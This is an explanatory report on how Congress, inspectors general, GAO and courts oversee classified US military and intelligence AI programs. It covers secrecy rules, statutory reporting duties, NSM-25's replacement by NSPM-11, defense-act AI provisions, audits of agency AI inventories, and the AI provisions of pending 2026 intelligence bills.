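# Proposals for Statutory Reporting and Cleared Independent Oversight of Classified AI Programs

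## What is a classified AI program, and who outside it can look in today?

A classified AI program is a government effort to develop, buy or use artificial intelligence whose existence, purpose or details are secret by law. In the United States, military and intelligence agencies use AI to sift intelligence, plan operations, probe computer networks and pick out possible targets, and much of that work is secret. The usual checks on government work poorly for these programs because journalists cannot get the records, people harmed by a decision rarely learn enough to sue, and most members of Congress never hear of the program. That leaves a short list of overseers with permission to see secrets: a few congressional committees, the agencies' internal watchdogs, Congress's audit office and one special court. Legislators, scholars and civil liberties groups have proposed strengthening that oversight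 by requiring agencies to report on their AI, sending in independent inspectors, or giving the public summaries with the protected details removed.

### How the secrecy works

A 2009 presidential order sorts official secrets into three levels by the harm their disclosure could do to national security: damage for "confidential" information, serious damage for "secret" information, and exceptionally grave damage for "top secret" information. A security clearance, granted after a background check, makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level. To get access, the person also needs a job-related reason, a rule known as need to know. For example, an analyst of North Korean missiles with a top secret clearance would not get the records of a Navy drone project, because the analyst's job doesn't require them.

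Agencies add compartments to protect their most sensitive work. A compartment is a secret program with its own access list. The Pentagon calls these special access programs, and the intelligence agencies call them controlled access programs. The Pentagon also has a lighter variant called alternative compensatory control measures. Compartments can hold subcompartments, and a person on one list may not know that another exists. Overseers cannot ask sensible questions about a program they have never heard of, so even a bare list of compartments is useful to them.

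Members of Congress need no clearance because their office gives them access. Their staff do need one, and few aides get access to the most restricted compartments. A member may therefore be briefed on a complicated system without an aide present who could explain it.

### What such a program can be

The clearest example of a classified AI program is a commercial model on a classified network. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time) on its classified networks. That morning's press release listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and a startup called Reflection. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The release gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). The agreements cover two network environments, Impact Level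 6 for information up to the secret level and Impact Level 7 for more sensitive material. Officials mentioned warfighting, intelligence and office work, but it is unclear how the department will actually use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

The public knows that this program and its limits exist, but the details of both are secret. *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the company's Pentagon agreement reflected its principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, out of the May agreements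 because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. The public can read about these promises and disputes but has no way to find out what the models do once they are on the network.

Other programs help find targets. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that the Defense Department uses computer vision, software that recognizes things in images, to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and ultimately potential targets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites press and think-tank reports that AI also identifies and ranks targets in real time during live operations.

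Another category is analysis systems. Pistillo and colleagues also point to reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses limited-release models to scan computer systems for exploitable weaknesses. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, described to a House subcommittee what such tools could do with personal data. His example was a language model that infers a person's tie to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and the location of a phone during services. Guariglia was describing a capability, not a confirmed program, and someone without a clearance can do little more than that.

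The word "program" fits some of these cases better than others. A targeting tool has a budget, a manager and perhaps a compartment. A general-purpose model on a secret network may have no compartment, and thousands of people may use it in thousands of ways that nobody planned when the department signed the contract. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own personnel, had passed 1.3 million users by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote in June 2026. It handles unclassified data, but people are likely to use models on classified networks in a similar way. Reporting laws based on counting compartments will miss much of that use.

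### Who may look in

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest claim to information about classified AI programs. Under the U.S. Code, the President must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones, and must promptly report illegal activities. The statute gives officials no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. For covert action, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the U.S. government's role, the committees may request any material an agency holds, including the legal basis. But agencies must provide this information only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", so an agency that wants to withhold something will cite this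 limit first.

The President does not need the committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity, but the committees have leverage through Congress's control of funding. As a rule, agencies may spend on intelligence only what Congress has specifically authorized, and may not spend on anything for which Congress has denied funds.

The defense committees, which authorize and fund the military, have similar power over the Pentagon's secret programs. Federal law also bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, from taking away any access to classified programs the committees already had when the defense act for fiscal year 2022 became law.

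Inspectors general work inside the agencies but outside the programs' chains of command. They can demand records, interview staff, audit and investigate, and they report to both Congress and the agency head, but they cannot order changes. The heads of the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, though they must then give Congress their reasons. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit arm, has a general right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses. But the President can exempt foreign intelligence work from such suits, so the office can more easily enforce its right to records from a Pentagon purchasing program than from a CIA analysis cell.

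The surveillance court, formally the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, is made up of federal judges who rule on requests to conduct certain kinds of surveillance. They usually hear only from the government's lawyers, and they consider an AI tool only if it bears on surveillance that needs their approval. They also rely on the government to describe its technology correctly. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes a case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misrepresented the process to the court. That case did not involve AI, but Deeks expects such errors to become common when AI is involved.

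Other democracies have comparable oversight bodies, but their right to see classified material does not always extend to current operations. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether the legislative oversight bodies of Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia could lawfully receive notice of a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorization. They concluded that at most one could. India's defense committee has no statutory right to classified operational briefings. Elsewhere, the law that gives a committee access to classified material often also withholds particular ongoing operations from it. The comparison is based on statutes and does not capture what officials tell committees informally.

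### What agencies must report, and when

Congress does not rely on its committees' requests alone. It has also written standing duties to report. Six of them matter most for secret programs, in the code as it stood in April 2026 for intelligence (title 50) and August 2025 for the armed forces (title 10):

| Duty | Who receives it | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to inform (50 U.S.C. 3091) | Intelligence committees | Continuous; illegal activity "promptly" |
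| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances | Before the action starts, with an allowance for late notice |
| Pentagon special access programs (10 U.S.C. 119) | Defense committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait before a program starts; 14 days' notice of a change in classification |
| Controlled access programs (50 U.S.C. 3091a) | Intelligence and appropriations committees, congressional leaders | Notice before creation; briefings at least twice a year; yearly lists |
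| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Defense committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
| Military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 484) | Defense committees | Every quarter, for the quarter before |

Covert action has the tightest rules. The President must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President may decide before signing a finding, but must have the decision recorded at the time and a written finding made within 48 hours. When the President confines notice to the eight leaders, the U.S. Code requires the President to give reasons in writing and, every 180 days, either widen access or give fresh reasons. These rules don't guarantee that the notice will be useful. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that observers described the notifications in one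 earlier period as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee leaders and one or two senior aides.

The larger problem is that most of the AI described above would never need a finding, because the definition of covert action excludes work whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional military activities and routine support to them. A model that summarizes intercepts falls under the first exclusion, and a targeting aid in an ordinary military campaign falls under the second.

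Reporting rules cover compartments better at intelligence agencies than at the Pentagon. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, the head of an intelligence agency may not create a controlled access program, or even a subcompartment, or spend intelligence funds on one, before notifying Congress. The notice goes to the two intelligence committees, the two appropriations committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate. Every agency head must also list active and ended compartments each year, which partly solves the problem of overseers not knowing which programs to ask about.

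At the Pentagon the equivalent yearly reports have lapsed, though a casual reader of the law would not notice. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, in a copy checked in August 2026, still has the Secretary of Defense submitting a report every March 1 with each program's description, milestones and costs. But in a 2016 act Congress set December 31, 2021 as the last date on which it would require either that report or the yearly one on new programs, according to the notes in the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code. The notice and the 30-day wait for new programs survive. So the defense committees learn of a special access program at its birth, and the statute no longer obliges anyone to tell them every year what has become of it. For software that changes with each update, that is a poor arrangement. (Agencies outside the Pentagon have special access reporting duties of their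 own under the U.S. Code.)

The 48-hour rule covers strikes and captures aimed at specific individuals, operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and rescues from hostile forces. Until a 2021 amendment, it excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The rule requires notice of the operation, so if software picked the target, the committees will learn of the strike but may learn nothing about the software. Their one way to ask about it is at the periodic briefings that the U.S. Code also requires on the personnel and equipment assigned to such operations, since a staffer could argue that a targeting model is equipment.

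The reporting rules for cyber operations come closest to what AI reporting might look like. The U.S. Code requires a quarterly briefing on offensive and significant defensive operations, command by command, including the legal authorities behind them and the readiness of the forces. The briefing comes with a classified summary and an unclassified memorandum. The Code also requires written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. For cyber weapons themselves, the Pentagon must send the committees the combined results of its legal reviews every quarter and notify them within 48 hours after each use of an approved weapon. Apart from some newer rules written for AI, the general reporting duties include no similar requirements for algorithms.

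Oversight is also split between military and intelligence law, a problem Malik and colleagues raise for offensive cyber operations. The defense committees oversee military operations, and the intelligence committees oversee covert action. If a military command and an intelligence agency use the same model, each set of committees may see only the use it oversees, and neither has a duty to combine its information with the other's.

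### The double black box

Even an overseer who receives all these reports on time, holds every clearance and is on every access list may be unable to tell why the AI system produced a given recommendation. Deeks calls this problem the "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, which hides the program from almost everyone. The inner box is the AI system, whose internal processes are generally opaque to users and even to its programmers.

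Oversight of secret work has always relied on asking officials for their reasons. An official who acted on a model's output may not know the reasons and so may be unable to explain them to a committee, which is a more serious problem than a shortage of technical staff. According to the Miller Center excerpt, the government's own lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used for training, so they cannot tell whether someone collected part of it without a required warrant. They also cannot easily find out which factors influenced the model's output. Power over the operation shifts toward the engineers who decide which outcomes the system should favor, few of whom have training in law or policy.

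AI also makes blame harder to assign in secret operations. After a secret drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an AI model was involved, responsibility for a mistake could lie with the operator, the agency that bought the system, the company that trained it or whoever supplied the data. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". Guariglia adds that companies' trade secrets now add to government secrecy, keeping training data and methods from independent auditors and people who sue.

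The inner box is less solid than the metaphor suggests. An overseer can ask how often a model mistook a civilian truck for a military one, on what test data, and how often the operators overruled it, all without following the model's internal computation. Agencies can answer these questions about behavior if somebody has run the tests and kept the logs, but if nobody has, a clearance will not help. Deeks's own account of Congress supports this more practical reading, since it describes committees that have access to highly classified programs but persistently struggle to understand the complex technology in them. Expertise and good records would fix a fair amount of that, even with the model's reasoning still obscure.

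Proposals to improve oversight fall into three groups. Reporting mandates would require agencies to send Congress specific facts by a set date, such as which AI systems they use, for what purposes, and how those systems have failed. These mandates are inexpensive and fit existing oversight procedures, but Congress would learn only what an agency knows and is willing to write down. Cleared inspectors, people from outside the program's chain of command with permission to examine it, could check the logs and test results themselves and find problems that managers had missed or chosen not to report, but only if they were given access to the program's compartment. Declassified summaries would give the public an account of a program with the protected details removed. Of the three, only these summaries reach voters, but they usually contain the least information because the agency has a large say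 in what is released.

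## What AI reporting rules already bind national security agencies, and have they been followed?

The White House and Congress have both imposed AI-specific reporting duties on military and intelligence agencies. The White House's most detailed set lasted about nineteen months before a new president replaced it. Congress's duties are still in force, and many of their first deadlines fell in 2026. It is hard to tell whether agencies have complied, because most of the reports go to officials and committees that don't have to disclose receiving them. Most civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI systems, so their record is the best available guide to what auditors find when they can check.

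### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. A framework issued with it set rules for "high-impact" uses of AI, roughly those that could put national security, safety or people's rights at serious risk. Every year, each agency had to give the White House an inventory of its high-impact uses, and its oversight officials had to report on its use of AI. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, describes other safeguards, including cost-benefit assessments, evaluation by an independent reviewer and channels for whistleblowers, but says agencies had sweeping discretion to waive them. A system could therefore appear in an agency's inventory without having gone through the safeguards, so a reader would also have needed the agency's list of waivers.

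The inventories could have informed Congress about AI, as the yearly lists of compartments inform it about secret programs, but agencies sent them to the White House. The intelligence committees could request an inventory under their general right to information, but only if they knew it existed and the agency didn't withhold it by invoking its duty to protect sensitive sources and methods.

The memorandum's standing became unclear after the change of administration in January 2025, and Toh called its fate uncertain that December, fourteen months after Biden signed it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance includes the framework, so the duty to compile inventories ended as well. NSM-25 had been in place long enough for at least one yearly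 round of inventories, but outsiders cannot tell whether every agency completed one, because the framework made the White House the judge of compliance.

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for secret networks, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The Secretary of Defense had until the same deadline, September 3, 2026, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex was also due by that date. The memorandum does not order officials to publish the AI policy, so its absence from public websites would not prove that they missed the deadline.

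The most precise reporting duty in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. No comparable reporting duty applies when an agency uses AI in a risky way, and no report under the memorandum goes to Congress.

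Outside commentators disagree about whether the change makes AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as a move to "a more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration initially left AI companies fairly free. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, disagrees in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. On reporting alone, EPIC has the better case so far, because the administration removed a specific duty and told officials to write a replacement, which may turn out stronger or weaker.

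### Autonomous weapons

Unlike a presidential memorandum, which a later president can rescind, a statute can be repealed only by Congress. Congress has added AI reporting duties piece by piece through the annual defense authorization act (NDAA). Autonomous weapons were an obvious subject because the Pentagon already had an approval process to report on.

That process comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service dates to November 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander may assess an area, deploy a weapon there and let it operate by itself. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development,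 and a slightly different group of three must approve it before use in operations. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need.

Since fiscal 2024, Congress has required the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires a separate written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the Secretary may attach a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

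In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The waiver notices should now allow the committees to tell which, at least for new cases. The committees will still get no notice of a weapon that the department classes as semi-autonomous, because such a weapon needs no senior review and so no waiver.

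Basumallik and colleagues also found that the department must give a waiver's expected duration but need not tell the committees if it later extends the waiver. A six-month waiver could run for years and might not appear in the yearly reports again. They suggest requiring a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its stated period, and regular updates on any waiver that has no end date.

NSPM-11 should also trigger the oldest of these duties. Once the Secretary changes the directive as the memorandum orders, the 30-day period for briefing the committees begins. The briefing will not be public, though the new directive may well be.

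### The fiscal 2026 defense act

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, also covers AI beyond weapons. Its most ambitious AI provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the military's second-ranking officer lead the committee, which must prepare policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist. These include artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. The committee's report to Congress's defense committees is due by January 31, 2027.

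The report must cover guardrails against misuse, ways for people to override AI systems, and the effects of advanced AI on commanders' control of operations. The department must publish the unclassified part. The required topics are matters of policy and forecasting, so the report could fully satisfy the statute without naming any system that the Pentagon runs on a classified network.

Basumallik and colleagues write that, as of June 30, 2026, no public material indicated whether the department had created the committee or whether it had met. This does not alarm them, because the act doesn't require the department to announce either step. They worry more about what the committee can achieve with no dedicated staff or budget and a duty to meet only once a quarter. If it started late, it might meet three or four times before its report was due. Senator Jim Banks asked the Secretary in a March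 letter for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the work moving.

Section 1533 comes closer to everyday oversight. It creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that must write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models and apply it to every "major" system. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments by January 2028. The second deadline falls twenty months after the Pentagon announced its agreements to put frontier models on classified networks, and companies will have replaced those models several times by then.

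The definition of "major" matters even more for secret programs because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those used solely for research, development or testing. A targeting model used by sixty cleared analysts in a compartment would fall below the threshold however serious its errors, while a chatbot that drafts memos for a whole command would meet it. Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that a workable law needs some cutoff but note that this one may exclude some of the systems that are most powerful and hardest to monitor.

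The defense committees receive all the reports and briefings below:

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 (fiscal 2024) | The department changes the directive | 30 days after the change | Briefing |
| Lethal autonomous weapons (fiscal 2025) | Calendar | Yearly through 2029 | Report |
| Autonomy waivers (fiscal 2026, sec. 1061) | The department issues a waiver | 30 days after the waiver | Unclassified notice, optional classified annex |
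| Security standards for AI contractors (sec. 1513) | Calendar | June 16, 2026 | Status update |
| Model assessment team (sec. 1533) | Each main milestone, starting with the team's creation, due June 1, 2026 | 30 days after the milestone | Briefing |
| AI test environments (sec. 1534) | Calendar | August 1, 2026 | Briefing |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (sec. 1535) | Calendar | January 31, 2027 | Unclassified report for publication, optional classified annex |

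Most of these duties concern the department's progress in building committees, standards and test environments. Only the two on weapons approvals and waivers require it to tell Congress about particular systems. A committee member could not learn from the scheduled reports which models analysts use on the secret networks or how often those models fail.

The intelligence agencies have lighter duties. Section 6602 requires their heads to track and evaluate how well their AI performs, including its safety, lawfulness and fairness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for models that are widely available to the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for several of the act's other AI provisions, says the tracking includes documenting each system's limits and the origin of its data. Toh calls the arrangement "threadbare" compared with the 2024 framework,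 but a useful sign that Congress considers the subject its responsibility. As both accounts describe it, Section 6602 requires agencies to keep records but not to send them to anyone. The records could still be useful to an inspector general or a committee that asks for them. The intelligence bills pending in 2026 would require agencies to report some of this information to Congress.

### What happened when auditors checked civilian agencies

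A December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish the lists. Because the lists were public, outsiders could count them.

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford identified 45 separate requirements in that order, an earlier one on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched public sources for evidence that officials had carried out each requirement and could verify fewer than 40 percent. They also looked for inventories and other required documents across as many as 220 agencies, and found that nearly half had published no inventory, including some that clearly used machine learning. An agency could have done the work and failed to post it. That is still a failure where the duty was to publish, but for the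 other requirements, actual compliance may have been higher than the Stanford figure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could go further because it can demand agency records. Its December 2023 audit covered 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 supplied complete information on every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Most large agencies therefore had an inventory within a year of the Stanford study, but checking only that an inventory existed would have missed these defects. GAO made recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten agreed with theirs.

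According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, since the total also rises when an agency lists old systems for the first time.

Two exemptions in OMB's rules keep most national security uses of AI out of the public inventory. The rules excuse the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. They also leave out AI in a "national security system" at any agency, which by law means a system that is used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, or that holds classified information. Ordinary office systems such as payroll don't qualify merely because a military agency runs them. The second exemption depends partly on where a model runs, so the FBI would have to list a document-summarizing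 tool used on an ordinary network but could leave out the same tool on a secret one. The 2024 framework had partly filled this gap with separate inventories for the White House. Its repeal reopened the gap until officials issue the policy that NSPM-11 ordered.

The Pentagon keeps its own inventory, which GAO has also audited. In 2022 GAO made seven recommendations, including that the department draw up a high-level plan for its inventory process and define responsibilities for its AI work. The Pentagon accepted all seven. The public version of that audit omits information the department considered sensitive. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives the department's latest count as 378 AI uses as of February. In the same audit, GAO also asks Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which suggests that the department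 had not carried them all out.

The Pentagon's own officials supplied the figure of 378, and its meaning depends on what they count as one use. If "chatbot for staff work" is a single entry, the inventory may be accurate but reveal almost nothing about how the more than one million users of the department's unclassified platform use it.

The audit also examined oversight staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had taken over, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said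 they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. None of this violated a reporting statute. But the AI strategy the Secretary issued in January 2026 contains the line "speed wins", and any new mandate would need the same kind of staff to test systems and write up the results.

### Met, missed or impossible to judge

Outsiders can confirm that national security agencies have met only a very few of their AI reporting duties. The Pentagon has compiled some kind of inventory, because it could give GAO a total, but outsiders can't tell whether that total is complete.

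Auditors have proved failures mainly at civilian agencies, which published inventories that auditors could check. At the Pentagon, they have documented understaffing and a council that stopped meeting, both lapses in the department's own plans. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the fiscal 2026 deadlines up to the end of June and identified none that the department demonstrably missed. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a missed briefing would leave no more public trace than one held on time.

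For almost all the other duties, outsiders cannot tell whether agencies have complied. These duties include the NSM-25 inventories, the creation of the Steering Committee, the briefings to the defense committees and the waiver notices. The absence of any known waiver notice could mean that the Pentagon issued no waivers, or that it issued some and told no one. It would be wrong to count these duties as broken, or for an agency to cite them as proof that oversight is working.

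Secrecy only partly explains why the public has no record of whether these documents were delivered. The content of an NSM-25 inventory was probably sensitive, but the fact that an agency had delivered it was not. The law requires a waiver notice to be unclassified, but Section 1061 does not require anyone to publish it. With almost no risk to security, Congress could require the agency or the receiving committee to post each report's title, due date and arrival date. For duties triggered by an event, such as a waiver, the agency could also certify each year how many such events occurred, even if there were none. Where even the number would reveal too much, the agency could send the certificate to the committees in classified form.

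A receipt would show whether a report was late or missing, but not whether it was accurate or complete. GAO examined twenty civilian inventories in 2023 and found gaps or errors in fifteen, all of which would have earned a receipt. Finding those problems took auditors who could compare the entries with the requirements. A similar review of classified AI would require someone with a clearance, access to the compartment and enough technical knowledge to notice which systems the agency has left out. Congress would have to write that access into the mandate, since GAO's access to intelligence records is weak and the committees have few staff to spare.

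The Steering Committee's report will be the first of these documents that the public can expect to read. The statute makes the report due to Congress on January 31, 2027, and requires the department to publish the unclassified part, but it sets no date for publication. If nothing has appeared by February, outsiders won't know whether the report is late.

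## What would the intelligence bills of 2026 make spy agencies report?

The fiscal 2026 act required intelligence agencies to track how well their AI works but not to send Congress the results. Three bills from 2026 take up the subject. The longest is S. 4615, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which devotes a title to AI. The House Intelligence Committee wrote its own version, H.R. 9624. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4402, a short bill on using AI to read surveillance data. As of early December 2026, there was no public record that Congress had enacted any of them.

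### The Senate bill's AI duties

Six sections of S. 4615 matter most for oversight of secret AI. All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Section | Who acts | What the intelligence committees get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 702, lethal targeting | Director of National Intelligence | One report, unclassified with an optional classified annex | 180 days |
| 703, AI agents | Director and the intelligence community's chief AI officer | No report | Access review within a year; no deadline for the guidance that follows |
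| 705, novel uses | Director, with the agency heads | Recurring classified report | 90 days, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
| 706, labeling | Director, with the agencies' chief AI officers | No report | Policy within 60 days |
| 707, accidental escalation | Head of the agencies' research arm, IARPA | Briefing | 180 days, or 30 days after the research ends if that is sooner |
| 710, software flaws | Director of the NSA | Report and briefing | 90 days |

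### Who decides what is "novel"?

Section 705 comes closest to prior notification. Twice a year, the Director would have to tell the committees about any novel use of AI that an agency "is considering employing" within the next year. Each entry would have to give the purpose, the hardware and software, the expected costs, the risks and the planned safeguards. It would also have to list the tests the agency has run, the tests it still needs, and whether it has the money for them. The testing requirement is a good one because an agency would have to put in writing that it was considering a tool it had not finished testing.

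The agencies would largely decide for themselves which uses are novel. A use counts as novel if it meets any one of three conditions, and the executive branch controls the wording that all three depend on.

One condition covers a capability that has not yet appeared in the agency's AI inventory. The agency writes the inventory, so if it words an entry broadly, fewer later uses will count as new. Suppose the CIA lists "language model for analytic support", and a year later officers start using the model to rank foreigners by how likely they are to accept money for secrets. The CIA could argue that it had already listed the capability. Read literally, the bill would also let the CIA add a new capability to the inventory shortly before a report was due and then leave it out of the report. The committees might not notice, because the bill doesn't require agencies to send them the inventories.

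Another condition covers a use that breaks a restriction in the inventory. Agencies write those restrictions too, and the condition cannot apply if they list none.

The remaining condition covers "high-impact" uses, as executive branch policies define the term. If the definition were broad, this would probably cover the CIA example regardless of what was in the inventory. When the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill on May 20, 2026, the framework issued with NSM-25 still defined the term for national security agencies, at least on paper. But President Trump rescinded that framework sixteen days later. The replacement policy may define the term again, and a later White House could narrow it without asking Congress. Writing the definition into the bill would solve this.

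Section 705 also doesn't make an agency wait to deploy a tool until it has reported it, although the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes these reports as coming before deployment. If an agency first considered a tool in April, just after one report, and deployed it in June, the next report would not arrive until the fall. The agency could then say it was no longer "considering" the tool because it was already using it. By contrast, the Pentagon must give notice of a new special access program and then wait 30 days before starting it.

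Section 711 of the same bill sets a tighter deadline. It bans AI models that have produced child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, and an agency that waives the ban must notify the committees within seven days. A similar rule for novel uses would close most of the timing gap. It might also reduce the number of reports the committees receive, since "considering" is broad enough for a cautious agency to report dozens of ideas that it later drops.

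Section 705 also wouldn't require agencies to report a tool's actual error rate after giving the committees a forecast of its risks. To learn that rate, the committees would have to request the performance records that agencies already keep under the fiscal 2026 act.

### Targeting and labels

Section 702 would require a review of AI in intelligence that the United States uses "to inform targeting decisions with lethal effects". The bill's examples go well beyond choosing the target and include spotting points of interest, studying a person's daily routine, checking proposed targets and estimating the effect on civilians. The Director would review the agencies' policies within 60 days and their workflows within 90.

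The resulting report must name the AI tools and the tasks they perform. It must explain how much autonomy each tool has and whether a person has to check its output before it goes out. It must also cover how agencies tell users about a tool's limits, such as the cutoff date of its training data. These are factual questions, so the committees would probably notice vague answers.

However, the Director would be reviewing the Director's own agencies, and would have to change only the policies that the Director "considers appropriate" to change. The report is due only once, so it would go out of date as agencies replaced their models. The report wouldn't have to include the number of errors or the number of strikes that relied on AI. The bill separately requires the National Intelligence Council, the senior analysts who write the agencies' joint assessments, to study how frontier models could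 introduce mistakes into targeting intelligence. The council must identify "the specific point and cause of error", which is difficult because a model's developers often cannot trace one. The Director must send Congress a report on the wider reviews and any new policies, but the bill doesn't clearly require the Director to send the council's study.

Only the intelligence committees would receive the report, although the military carries out most strikes. The report would have to describe how the agencies and the armed forces divide the work, so the committees would at least learn which parts they cannot see. The Senate Intelligence Committee says a similar split exists in space programs, where barriers between military and intelligence compartments "impede oversight". Targeting software that belongs to the military falls under the defense bills.

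Section 706 would require labels on AI output that goes into intelligence for lethal targeting. Each label must state that AI was used, which system it was, what task it performed and whom to ask about it. The label must stay visible to anyone who handles the data "on a system of the intelligence community". An Army officer logged into an intelligence network would see it, but if the officer copied the coordinates into a military targeting system, the label could disappear without violating the rule. Senator Mark Kelly's office describes the requirement more broadly in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, saying that everyone who uses the information, including military personnel, will see the label and that it will prompt extra checks where appropriate.

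The rule applies to agencies whose intelligence "could reasonably be judged useful" for lethal targeting, and the agency would presumably make that judgment first. Drone footage of a militant camp clearly qualifies, but a report on a militant leader's bank transfers might not, even if it later helped someone find the leader.

Although no report on the labels would go to Congress, they could be one of the bill's more useful provisions. An inspector general could pick a hundred targeting reports and use the labels to count how many relied on AI and identify which models they used. Today an inspector would have to reconstruct that from interviews.

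### Agents, accidents and software flaws

Section 703 deals with AI agents, which the bill defines as systems that plan their own steps toward a goal and can carry them out directly on computer systems or data. The definition excludes tools that only advise a person who then acts, so software that recommends targets to an analyst would not count.

This section sets the strictest limit in the AI title. The Director may not let an outside department use intelligence information in an AI agent until the Director has reviewed the systems that control who can see what. That review is due within a year. It must examine whether agents can identify themselves as nonhuman and whether officials can trace each action to a cleared person the agent was working for. In effect, the review covers how need-to-know should apply to software that can open thousands of files in an afternoon.

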